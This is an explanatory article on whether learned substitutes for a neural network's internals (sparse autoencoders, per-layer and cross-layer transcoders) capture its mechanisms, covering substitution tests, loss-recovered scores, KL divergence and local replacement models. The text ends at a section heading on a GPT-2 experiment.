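# Do learned substitutes for a neural network's internals capture its mechanisms?

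## Learned substitutes and what a substitution test asks

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a neural network arrives at its outputs by examining the calculations inside it. The network is usually a language model, which has learned from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Nobody designed its inner calculations, and they do not come in units that a person can readily understand. Researchers therefore often train a second network, built to be easier to read, to imitate one part of the first. They then replace that part with the imitation and measure how well the model still works. If the model works well, they tend to treat the imitation as a description of the part it replaced.

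The imitation is called a learned substitute, and the check is called a substitution test. A good result doesn't prove that the substitute works the way the model does, because a substitute can preserve the model's outputs while producing them differently. A description of the model based on such a substitute would be wrong, perhaps in the unfamiliar situations where people most want a correct one.

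### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector, a list of numbers that successive layers revise. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of layer ℓ as two additions:

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

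The vector h is the residual stream. Attention and the MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) both read from it and add their results to it, so at any depth it equals the starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. (The equations leave out a rescaling step, layer normalisation.)

Attention carries information between positions in the text. If a passage mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt", attention lets the model look back and fetch "Sally". The MLP works on each position by itself:

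$$\mathrm{MLP}(h) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

Here W₁ maps the vector to a longer one, σ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and W₂ maps the result back to the original size. Often σ is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of σ's output are the layer's neurons. An activation is the vector of numbers the network holds at one layer and position while processing an input.

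Every component adds its result to a shared total, so a researcher can replace one component's contribution without modifying the rest of the network. Transcoders usually replace MLP layers and leave attention unchanged.

### Why neurons seemed the wrong units

Reading an MLP layer neuron by neuron is difficult because some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated kinds of input. A reader learns very little from knowing that such a neuron is active. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons and found one that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

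A popular explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept a direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case, in which two independent concepts, each present with probability p, share a single number, h = f₁ − f₂. A nonlinear readout can map positive values of h to the first concept and negative values to the second. This fails only when both concepts are present and cancel out, which happens with probability p². The readout recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each concept's variation, or about 99 per cent when p is 0.01, while a linear readout recovers at most half. Two concepts can therefore share one dimension with little loss if both are rare and the readout is nonlinear.

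Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models, and polysemantic neurons are weaker evidence for it than they may seem, because they can also arise without it. Bricken and colleagues give an example with one on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive concepts, each followed by a different next token. The model's average prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron responds to one concept and about 0.7 if it responds to two, so training favors the polysemantic neuron even though nothing in the model is in superposition.

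The case against neurons has also weakened. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons in each layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B and trained one linear map to correct the result. This kept the model's output probabilities closer to the original's than transcoders did, although the transcoders reproduced the MLP's output more accurately. They also found that many transcoder features nearly duplicate single neurons, and that these features account for roughly half of all feature activity in late layers. Neurons still did badly on fine distinctions. In a test with 1,500 two-word phrases, the best-matching transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6 per cent of cases, while the best-matching neuron almost never did.

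### Four kinds of substitute

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rebuilds an activation x from a small number of active features. Each feature has a rule for when it is active and a direction it writes. Bricken and colleagues define the strength of feature i, and the rebuilt activation, as

$$f_i(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x-b_d)+b_e\big)_i, \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where d_i is the feature's direction. Training lowers a loss with two terms, which *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) gives in this form:

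$$\mathcal{L} = \|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction. The second, the sparsity term, adds up the strengths of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and α sets the balance between the two terms. The usual measure of sparsity is L0, the average number of features active per token. For their 512 neurons, Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features on 8 billion activations. With that many features, many different combinations could reconstruct the same activation, and the sparsity term favours those that use few features. Without it, the SAE could learn to copy its input, which would pass any substitution test without explaining anything about the network.

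(Many papers use "feature" both for the units of a substitute and for the concepts that the network itself represents. Shi and colleagues call the former "latents" instead, because whether the two coincide is the very thing that remains to be established.)

An SAE describes what the network represents at one point, but not how an MLP layer turns one set of features into the next. Putting SAEs on either side of the layer does not help much, because the path between two features can run through a huge number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that sits before an MLP layer. An experiment on one input might show that this feature helps to activate some feature after the layer, but it cannot show whether English surnames would do the same, or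 whether there are inputs on which the Polish feature is active and the later one is not.

Their answer is the transcoder, which reads the MLP layer's input and predicts its output:

$$z(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}x+b_{enc}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{dec}\,z(x)+b_{dec}$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z(x)\|_1$$

A transcoder has almost the same form as an SAE but a different target, which helps when tracing influence between layers. Transcoder features write into the residual stream by addition, so the direct contribution of feature i in one layer to the input of feature j in a later layer is z_i(d_i · e_j), where d_i is the direction that i writes and e_j the direction that j reads. The dot product is fixed once training ends, so only z_i depends on the text. But the dot product is a property of the transcoder and, as Shi and colleagues point out, describes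 the model only to the extent that the transcoder approximates the MLP, and nobody propagates the approximation error into the traced connections.

A per-layer transcoder (PLT) is a transcoder whose features write only to the layer they belong to, and covering a whole model takes one for each MLP layer. Those in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) have 163,840 features each. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) drops the restriction. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a project at the AI company Anthropic, let each feature read the residual stream x^ℓ at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

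$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{enc}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU gives zero until its input passes a learned threshold. All layers train together on the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell}\|\hat{y}^{\ell}-y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|W_{dec,i}^{\ell}\|\,a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

in which y^ℓ is the real MLP output and W_{dec,i}^ℓ collects everything that feature i writes. The tanh function levels off for large values, so the penalty comes closer to counting active features than to adding up their strengths. Setting every decoder between different layers to zero turns a CLT back into a set of PLTs, which is why *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) treats the ordinary transcoder as a degenerate case of the CLT.

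The extra freedom requires more decoder matrices, with a 32-layer model needing 32 for PLTs and 528 for a CLT. But the CLT's explanations are shorter. On one analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues found that the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps with PLTs to 2.3 with a CLT.

| Substitute | What it reads | What it learns to match | What it replaces |
|---|---|---|---|
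| SAE | an activation | the same activation | that activation |
| Transcoder | an MLP layer's input | that layer's output | one layer's computation |
| PLTs, one per layer | each MLP layer's input | the output of the same layer | each layer's computation, separately |
| CLT | the residual stream at every layer | the outputs of all MLP layers | the MLP computation of many layers, jointly |

### Running the test

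A substitution test runs the model twice on the same text. The first run is normal. The second is also normal up to a chosen point, where the substitute takes the activation it needs as input and its output replaces the model's own. Every later layer then runs with its original weights, and the researcher compares the outputs of the two runs. Dunefsky and colleagues do this over a large dataset and report the rise in prediction loss. Others rescale that figure into "loss recovered", measure how much the output probabilities change, or count how often the most likely next token stays the same.

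The procedure is the same for every substitute, but the question it puts is not. With an SAE, the layers below have already done their work by the time the overwriting happens, and the test asks whether a few features preserve what the layers above need. With a transcoder, the MLP layer's own calculation disappears and the transcoder has to do the job. In a replacement model, which exchanges all the MLP layers at once, attention runs as usual and each transcoder must read a residual stream that earlier transcoders have already altered, although in training it saw only activations from the original model. (A local replacement model avoids the problem for a single prompt by adding the errors back in, so that its output matches exactly.)

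### Three claims in one score

People cite good scores to support three different claims: that the substitute carries enough information, that its parts mean something, and that it computes by the same steps as the model.

Output agreement bears most directly on the claim about information. If the later layers make nearly the same predictions from the substitute's output, then that output contains the information required for those predictions, at least on the texts in the test. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) shows how little this implies about anything else. It examines a method in which one network translates an activation into English and a second translates the English back into an activation. The English passes if the result is close to the original activation. But a sentence can be specific enough to identify an activation and still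 be wrong about what the activation does, much as a catalogue number can identify a book without describing it. Šekrst and Geld see a similar gap in SAEs, whose training rewards accurate reconstruction from few features, whether or not anyone can read those features.

Showing that the parts mean anything therefore requires separate evidence. Usually a person or a language model looks at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and tries to name what they share. Dunefsky and colleagues did this blind for 50 random transcoder features and 50 random SAE features from one layer of a 410-million-parameter model, and judged 41 and 38 of them interpretable, respectively. This shows that the features follow patterns in text, but not that the model uses those patterns. A label that fits the examples may also describe only something that tends to occur alongside the feature's real trigger.

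A mechanistic explanation needs the claim about steps. Ameisen and colleagues call this property mechanistic faithfulness, and they assess it separately from how interpretable the features are and how well the replacement model's outputs match. Shi and colleagues place it at the top of a six-level scale of claims about features, two levels above functional substitution. An account reaches the top level only if it predicts the effects of changes to the network or its input that were not used to fit it. Dunefsky and colleagues, however, use "faithfulness" alone to mean small reconstruction error and a small rise in loss, so two papers can both report a faithful transcoder and mean different things.

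### Two ways to sort a list

In *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, Olah (2025) explains the gap with sorting algorithms. To sort the list 4, 2, 3, 1, insertion sort takes one number at a time and slides it into place among those before it. Merge sort puts each half in order and then merges the halves.

| | Insertion sort | Merge sort |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4 2 3 1 | 4 2 3 1 |
| After step 1 | 2 4 3 1 | 2 4 3 1 |
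| After step 2 | 2 3 4 1 | 2 4 1 3 |
| After step 3 | 1 2 3 4 | 1 2 3 4 |

If one routine replaces the other inside a larger program, the final results are the same on every list, so a substitution test gives a perfect score. But someone who used merge sort to explain a program that runs insertion sort would be wrong about the second step and would mispredict the effect of tampering. Overwriting the first number with 9 just before the last step makes insertion sort end with 1, 9, 3, 4 and merge sort end with 1, 3, 9, 4. This is why Ameisen and colleagues measure mechanistic faithfulness by disturbing the model and its replacement in the same way and comparing the effects. Šekrst and Geld liken the replacement model to a model organism in biology, a manageable stand-in from which researchers draw conclusions by similarity. They argue that matching outputs is a behavioural criterion, which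 rates two mechanisms as equally faithful whenever their outputs agree in the tests.

In an August 2025 note presented as informal and low-confidence, Olah says this became a serious problem with the move from SAEs, which model representation, to transcoders, which model computation. An SAE's features describe what an activation contains. If they are understandable and add up to the activation, the description is valid, even if it makes the computation awkward to follow. A transcoder can have clean features and a small error on its training data but still get from input to output by a different route from the original network's, which may give different answers on other data. Olah admits that he did not fully appreciate at the time how radical the change was.

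The same note gives the best reason not to be too alarmed, which is that each transcoder has to predict the actual contents of the residual stream after a single nonlinear step, not just the model's final answer. That leaves much less room for a different mechanism. The two sorting algorithms, for example, produce the same final list but would fail a comparison of their lists after every step. This stricter test seems to rule out most of the more extreme possibilities. But a transcoder can still compute a step differently from the model, and Olah constructs a toy case in which a transcoder learns a feature that the function it imitates does not have.

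CLTs also loosen the constraint. They must still match the MLP output at every layer, but they may do so with features that read the residual stream many layers earlier. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the PLTs showed a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features at the first layer. The CLT's graph is far easier to read, but it omits an interaction that the PLTs showed, in which Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then kept reinforcing each other. If the model works that way, the CLT has reached the right output by a shortcut that the model does not take.

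## How much of the model's performance survives the substitution

The standard score in a substitution test is loss recovered, which is based on the model's prediction loss, or cross-entropy loss. This is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. A lower loss is better, and a loss of 3.0 corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 5 per cent.

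### Loss recovered and its reference points

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) describes the calculation, which adds a third run to the usual two, with zeros in place of the activation. The score is the share of the damage from the zeros that the substitute avoids:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{substituted}}}{L_{\text{zero}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

A substitute that always outputs zeros scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1.

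In an invented example, a model has a loss of 3.0, which rises to 3.3 with an SAE in place and to 10.0 with the activations set to zero. The SAE has recovered 6.7 of the 7.0 points of damage, or 96 per cent. If the researcher uses the average activation instead of zeros, the loss rises only to 6.0, and the same SAE has recovered 2.7 of 3.0 points, or 90 per cent. The share of the damage that remains has more than doubled, from 4 to 10 per cent, even though the model with the SAE in place performs exactly as well as before.

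Zero ablation makes the substitute look better than it is because setting activations to zero harms the model much more than removing their information would. In the example, it leaves the model with a loss of 10.0, close to the 10.8 it would get by guessing at random among 50,000 tokens. Activations usually have an average some way from zero, and later layers have learned to work with that average. Zero ablation removes both the average and the information specific to the text, while mean ablation removes only the latter.

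Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, consider mean ablation the better justified of the two. They point out that an SAE with fewer and fewer active features ought to approach a score of zero, which happens only with the mean as the reference. In the invented example, an SAE whose features never activate, and which outputs the average every time, would have a loss of 6.0. Measured against zeros it would score 57 per cent while passing on nothing about the text. (Mean ablation has its own complication, since someone has to decide which texts to average over.)

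A high score can also hide a large loss of ability. If a much weaker language model gave the right token, on average, half the probability that the original gives it, its loss would be about 3.7. The formula would then give it a score of 90 per cent, but nobody would call it a 90 per cent complete account of the original. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues make the same objection in general terms in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024): zeroing the residual stream raises the loss so much that a substitute can score well even if it explains the model's behaviour very poorly.

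Comparing scores from different parts of a network is even riskier. Deleting one MLP layer's output usually raises the loss far less than deleting the residual stream, because the other layers' outputs remain. If deleting an MLP output raises the loss by 0.5 and replacing it with an SAE raises the loss by 0.1, the SAE scores 80 per cent. The SAE in the earlier example scored 96 per cent, even though it raised the loss three times as much. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that residual-stream SAEs tend to score much higher than those for MLP or attention outputs, and suggest that the raw increase in loss may be more informative.

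The choice of reference doesn't affect how two SAEs at the same point in the same model rank, because the zero-ablation score, the mean-ablation score and the raw increase differ only by a shift and a change of scale. But it changes the percentage, which matters to a reader who takes "96 per cent" to mean that the substitute captures 96 per cent of something.

### Other measures of the damage

The raw increase in loss needs no reference point. In the invented example it is 0.3, which means that the probability of the right token has fallen by about a quarter on average. But it is hard to say whether that is a large increase. The average also doesn't show how the damage is spread. A rise of 0.03 could come from a slight effect on every token or from a rise of 3.0 on one token in a hundred. The average can therefore be small even if the substitute does badly on the tokens that involve the behaviour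 the researcher wants to explain.

Gao and colleagues wanted a measure that was meaningful in absolute terms, so they asked how much compute it would take to train a language model to the same loss as the altered one. They trained their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, on 40 billion tokens of activations from five-sixths of the way through OpenAI's GPT-4. With this SAE in place, GPT-4's loss matched that of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE scored 98.2 per cent on the zero-ablation scale.

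The two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as compute grows. If loss were proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, training with a tenth of the compute would raise it by only 12 per cent. A small rise in loss can therefore correspond to a large drop in ability. The compute measure is hard to obtain, though, because it requires a family of smaller models trained in the same way, or at least a reliable curve relating compute to loss. It also measures the size of the shortfall without identifying what the model has lost. GPT-4 with an SAE inside it might make different mistakes from a smaller model with the same loss.

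KL divergence compares the altered model with the original instead of with the text. For a single prediction, let p be the original model's probabilities, q the altered model's, and d the true frequencies with which each token t follows. The increase in loss and the KL divergence are then

$$\Delta L = \sum_t d(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_t p(t)\,\log\frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

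Both measures add up the same log ratios and differ only in whether the weights come from the text or from the original model. If the original model's probabilities matched the text perfectly, the two measures would be equal.

The change in loss and the KL divergence can differ on any given token. Suppose the original model gives Paris a probability of 0.6, Lyon 0.3 and Nice 0.1, and the altered model swaps the probabilities of Lyon and Nice. If the next word is Paris, the loss does not change, but the KL divergence is 0.22.

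Interpretability researchers disagree about whether KL or loss is the better target. Some favour KL because they think a faithful substitute should preserve all the model's probabilities, including its mistakes. Loss can improve even when the substitute departs from the model. If the model is confidently wrong and the substitute makes it less confident, the loss falls, and loss recovered goes above 100 per cent. Other researchers doubt that a good explanation has to preserve everything. When the right token loses probability, the substitute has very likely dropped something the model had learned, but shifts in probability among wrong tokens may be noise that doesn't need explaining. KL partly addresses this concern because it gives little weight to tokens to which the original model gave low probability.

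KL divergence seems better for testing whether the substitute behaves like the model, since the model's errors are part of its behaviour. Loss is more useful for measuring how much of the model's skill survives. Neither measure determines how large a change must be to matter, so researchers have to choose that threshold themselves.

The simplest alternative is to count how often the altered model's most likely next token matches the original's. This top-token agreement is easy to understand but discards most of the information in the probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40, a tiny disturbance can swap their order, which counts as a complete failure. Yet a fall in the top token's probability from 0.95 to 0.40 counts as perfect agreement if that token is still the most likely.

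How accurately a substitute reproduces the activation only partly predicts how much the substitution harms the model's output. Gao and colleagues found a power law relating reconstruction error to both KL divergence and loss when they held the number of active features fixed and changed only the size of the SAE. The relationship did not hold in other conditions, for example when they changed the number of active features after training. At the same reconstruction error, SAEs that keep only the k strongest features harmed the output less than other kinds did, so some errors evidently affect the later layers more than others of the same size.

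### Current scores on SAEBench

Many recent SAE papers report scores from *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of eight evaluations released with more than 200 SAEs. Its cross-entropy score is loss recovered, with zero ablation as the reference. Its KL score rescales KL divergence in a similar way.

By these measures current SAEs look nearly perfect. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives the following baseline figures for Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google:

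| | Cross-entropy score | KL score | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 6 | 0.990 | 0.992 | 0.871 |
| Layer 10 | 0.990 | 0.991 | 0.867 |

The SAEs miss about 13 per cent of the variation in the activations, but their cross-entropy score is 0.990, a loss of only 1 per cent. Perhaps most of the missing variation has little effect on the model's predictions. But that 1 per cent is a share of a very large amount of damage, so it can still be substantial. At a score of 0.982, GPT-4 performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute.

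The same paper gives a reason to doubt that the cross-entropy score tracks the quality of the features. It also tests the SAEs on versions of the model after different pruning methods have removed half the weights. With the crudest method, which deletes the weights closest to zero, the cross-entropy score at layer 6 fell only from 0.990 to 0.954, but another SAEBench score fell from 0.24 to 0.09. That second score measures whether switching off a few features can stop a classifier from relying on a misleading cue, such as a person's gender when the task is to identify their profession. An SAE can evidently keep most of its cross-entropy score while becoming much less useful for separating one concept from another.

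Karvonen and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they compared SAE designs. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn a small set of general features nested inside larger sets of more specific ones, did slightly worse than other SAEs on the usual trade-off between sparsity and fidelity, but they did best on five of the eight metrics. Several designs promoted mainly for better reconstruction scored about the same as one another on the rest of the benchmark.

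Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence against treating a high score as a sign that an SAE has learned the right features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, they trained SAEs on 5, 25, 50 or 500 million activations and kept everything else the same. On Gemma 2 2B, the SAEs trained on 5 million activations scored only modestly lower on loss recovered than those trained on 500 million, and those trained on 25 or 50 million generally came very close. They paired each feature of a smaller-data SAE with at most one feature of the 500-million SAE, and counted a pair as a strict match only if the two features agreed closely in what they read and what they wrote. In one design, 2 per cent of features had a strict match at 5 million activations and 29 per cent at 50 million.

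Two SAEs can therefore preserve a similar share of the model's performance with almost entirely different lists of features. At most one of the lists can be the set of units that the model uses. The 2 per cent figure may overstate the disagreement, because different features can span much the same space. Ghosh and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the features that change from one training run to the next contribute little to reconstruction. They also prove that, under certain conditions, the lists would converge with enough data. One condition is that all the best solutions to the training problem share a single set of features, which nobody has shown for a real language model.

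Gao and colleagues give an extreme example. An SAE with unlimited features and only one active at a time could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate feature for each possible activation. It would have a perfect loss score and the greatest possible sparsity, but would be, in their words, "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

### Replacing every MLP layer at once

SAEBench inserts one substitute at one point in the model and leaves the rest unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues set a much harder test by replacing all the MLP layers of a small 18-layer research model with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). With the largest CLT, which had 10 million features, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts.

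The 50 per cent figure comes from a harder test than running text would give. Ameisen and colleagues sampled prompts at random from ordinary text, but kept only those where the original model predicted the next token correctly and gave it a probability below 80 per cent. They did this to exclude "boring" tokens, such as the second half of a common word. Running text contains many tokens that are almost certain, and any competent substitute would get them right. The figure is also far above chance, since guessing among tens of thousands of tokens would almost never succeed.

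The filter also keeps only prompts that the original model gets right, so the replacement model agrees with it exactly when the replacement is right too. A separate language model that had learned the same facts about English in a different way would also agree with the original on many of these prompts. The result shows that much of the model's ability survives, but we can't tell from it whether the replacement imitates the model or is independently competent. Including prompts that the original gets wrong would have helped, because two systems that reach their answers differently are less likely to share a mistake than a correct answer.

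Agreement rose with the number of features, and CLTs did better than per-layer transcoders with the same total number of features. Both beat a version of the original model that kept only its most strongly active neurons. The largest CLT's reconstruction error at each layer averaged 11.5 per cent, with 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, a CLT with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent, with 235 active per token. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models need larger SAEs to reach the same error.

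An error of 11.5 per cent at each layer may sound too small to spoil half the predictions. The difficulty is that each transcoder receives the results of the errors before it. Write h for the original model's residual stream and ĥ for the replacement model's, and let δ = ĥ − h be the gap between them. To keep the formula short, leave out attention and let each transcoder T write only to its own layer. Then

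$$\delta_\ell = \delta_{\ell-1} + \big[T_\ell(\hat h_{\ell-1}) - T_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big] + \big[T_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) - \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h_{\ell-1})\big]$$

The gap between the substituted model's activations and the original's after a layer has three parts: the gap before the layer, the change in the transcoder's output caused by that gap, and the error the transcoder would make on the correct input. Training reduces only the last part, and a small distortion in the input can switch a feature on or off by pushing it across its threshold.

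The damage depends on how the layers' errors combine. Suppose each of 17 layers adds an error of length 0.05. The total error is about 0.2 if the errors point in unrelated directions and 0.85 if they all point the same way. In the second case, if each layer also enlarges the error it receives by 10%, the total is about 2.0. Attention can add to the error because it also reads the altered residual stream and may retrieve information from the wrong position. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature that wrongly activates can also add error to many later layers.

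*Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) shows the accumulation by replacing more and more layers of CLIP, a model that classifies an image by finding the class name whose vector lies closest to the image's. CLIP's image network cuts the image into patches, treats each as a token, and adds one class token, whose final vector represents the whole image. The CLTs in the table below reproduced about 90 per cent of the variation in the MLP outputs. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

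| Images | Original model | Last 5 layers replaced, all tokens | All 12 layers replaced, all tokens | All 12 layers replaced, class token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 61.65 | 62.08 | 51.12 | 61.74 |
| COCO | 43.12 | 43.10 | 39.12 | 43.36 |
| ImageNet-100 | 80.42 | 80.44 | 68.90 | 80.86 |

Replacing the last five layers doesn't reduce accuracy, but replacing all twelve lowers it by between 4 and 12 percentage points. Errors in how the early layers process the patches have the most layers left in which to grow. With all twelve layers replaced, per-layer transcoders did slightly better than CLTs, reaching 53.89 per cent on CIFAR-100 and 70.10 per cent on ImageNet-100. Ameisen and colleagues found the opposite order in a language model.

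The apparent complete success in the last column comes from a much easier test. The class token collects information from the patches through attention, and in this test the patches still go through their original MLP layers, so most of the original computation is still running. Several entries in the table are also slightly higher than the original model's accuracy. This may be chance, but a replacement that gets more images right than the original must disagree with it on some images, and those disagreements raise the replacement's accuracy.

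### The local replacement model

Since a replacement model that fails on half the prompts is a poor basis for explaining any one of them, Ameisen and colleagues don't use it to trace how the model reaches an answer. They build a local replacement model for each prompt. They first run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the scaling factors in its normalisation steps, and the output of every MLP layer. In the local model they hold the recorded attention patterns and scaling factors fixed, and they add to each transcoder's output whatever it got wrong on this prompt. For a per-layer transcoder, with x₀ as the layer's original input, the replaced layer computes

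$$T(x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \mathrm{MLP}(x_0) - T(x_0)$$

At x = x₀ the two T terms cancel, leaving MLP(x₀). Each layer then passes the next the same input as in the original model, so no errors accumulate and the final output matches the original's.

An exact match on the prompt is no evidence that the transcoder is good, because any transcoder would produce one. If a transcoder always output zero, the error term would equal the entire MLP output, and the local model would still match the original perfectly. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which agrees with a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere. They measure how far the local model diverges from the original by perturbing both in the same way.

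In a study of image generation, the substitutes matched the original model more closely when error terms were included. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) trained transcoders for FLUX.1 [schnell], a model that turns random noise into a picture in four steps. They covered 16 of its 57 blocks, with one transcoder for the image side and one for the text side of each, and compared the generator's final output vectors with and without the substitutes on 512 prompts. With all 32 transcoders and no error terms, the average cosine similarity to the original was 0.784 (1 means the same direction). With error terms, and with the substitution made in only one of the four steps at a time, it was between 0.985 and 1.000.

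The small shortfall in the second test comes from rounding in the computer's arithmetic. The mean squared difference was 0.00008 for a substitution in the last step and 0.025, about 300 times as much, for one in the first step, with three more steps to follow. Mazur and colleagues attribute the increase to the later steps amplifying the rounding errors. The errors of an imperfect transcoder can be amplified in the same way.

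The figure of 0.784 is harder to judge because there is no reference point, such as the similarity between pictures from two unrelated prompts. The pictures kept their overall composition, object placement and general style, while textures, small objects and sharp edges changed. Mazur and colleagues conclude that the transcoders are faithful enough for tracing circuits, but similar pictures are evidence only that the outputs agree.

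Because the output of a local replacement model always matches the original model's, researchers need another measure of how much the transcoder contributes. Ameisen and colleagues compute two scores from the attribution graph, a diagram of the local model in which the nodes are features, input tokens and error terms, and each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another. Error nodes influence later nodes but receive no influence themselves, so an explanation traced back to one stops there. The completeness score is the share of influence entering the nodes that comes from features or input tokens instead of errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more for the output. The replacement score is stricter because it considers whole paths from input to output and gives the share of influence that travels along paths that pass only through features.

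In example graphs for one prompt, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61, while the per-layer transcoders had 0.78 and 0.37. The CLT also scored higher on average across many prompts, and switching from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved the scores more than any other change of method.

The two kinds of transcoder are almost equal on completeness, so the large difference in their replacement scores may come mostly from path length. If features supply 80 per cent of the influence at each step, as in the CLT, a path of 2.3 steps avoids errors 60 per cent of the time. With the other transcoder's 78 per cent and 3.7 steps, the figure is 40 per cent. This is only a rough calculation, because the path lengths are the ones Ameisen and colleagues give for their prompt about capital cities. The CLT seems to score higher mainly because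 its paths have fewer steps. Shorter paths make the graph easier to read, but the model may really take some of the missing steps, as with the Copenhagen and Denmark features that the CLT's graph left out. A higher replacement score could then go with a less accurate account of the mechanism.

The graphs people read explain less than these scores indicate, because researchers prune them to a manageable size and count what they remove as error. On one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness score of 0.87, while the default amount of pruning left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70. In Mazur and colleagues' pruned graphs for their image generator, features accounted for 46 per cent of the input to target features on the image side, and error nodes for 30 per cent. For targets on the text side, features accounted for 84 per cent.

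### A figure of 98.7 per cent

One recent result seems to show that whole-model replacement now works almost perfectly. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how language models operate an AI agent's memory. The model writes facts from a conversation into a store, decides whether to add, update, delete or leave entries, and later reads from the store to answer questions. They replaced every MLP layer in Qwen 3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters with a per-layer transcoder. For the smallest model, the replacement's most likely token matched the original's on 98.7 per cent of prompts. The other sizes scored between 97.3 and 98.7 per cent, and the average KL divergence was below 0.003 at every size.

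This result comes from a narrower test than the 50 per cent of Ameisen and colleagues, so the gap doesn't show that transcoders have improved by that much. Mao and colleagues used 50 prompts for each of the three operations, so 98.7 per cent is 148 prompts out of 150. All the prompts follow fixed templates, and Mao and colleagues tested a single position in each, straight after formatting that determines what sort of token must follow. For the managing operation, only four answers make sense. Ameisen and colleagues drew on varied text and excluded every prompt on which the model gave one token a probability above 80 per cent.

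Mao and colleagues trace circuits using a local replacement model with error terms, but they do not state whether their agreement test also included those terms. If it did, agreement should have been complete except where rounding changed the result of a close call, and 148 out of 150 would be unsurprising. If it did not, the transcoders did very well on a narrow set of prompts.

The answer matters for one of their main findings. In the smallest model, they detect a circuit for managing memories but none for writing or reading them, and they argue that the 98.7 per cent agreement rules out poor transcoders as the reason. That argument needs a test without error terms, because with them a transcoder that had learned nothing about writing or reading memories would have agreed with the model just as often.

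## Comparison with random errors of the same size

Loss recovered compares a substitute with having no activation at all. A more demanding control compares the substitute's errors with random errors of the same size. Suppose an SAE turns the activation x into the reconstruction x̂. The researcher draws a random direction u of length 1 and also runs the model on

$$x_{\text{random}} = x + \varepsilon u, \qquad \varepsilon = \|x-\hat{x}\|$$

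Both points are equally far from the true activation. If the SAE's point does more damage, its error lies in a direction to which the later layers are more sensitive than usual. (This control randomises only the errors, whereas *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the SAE itself random parts.)

### An experiment on GPT-2

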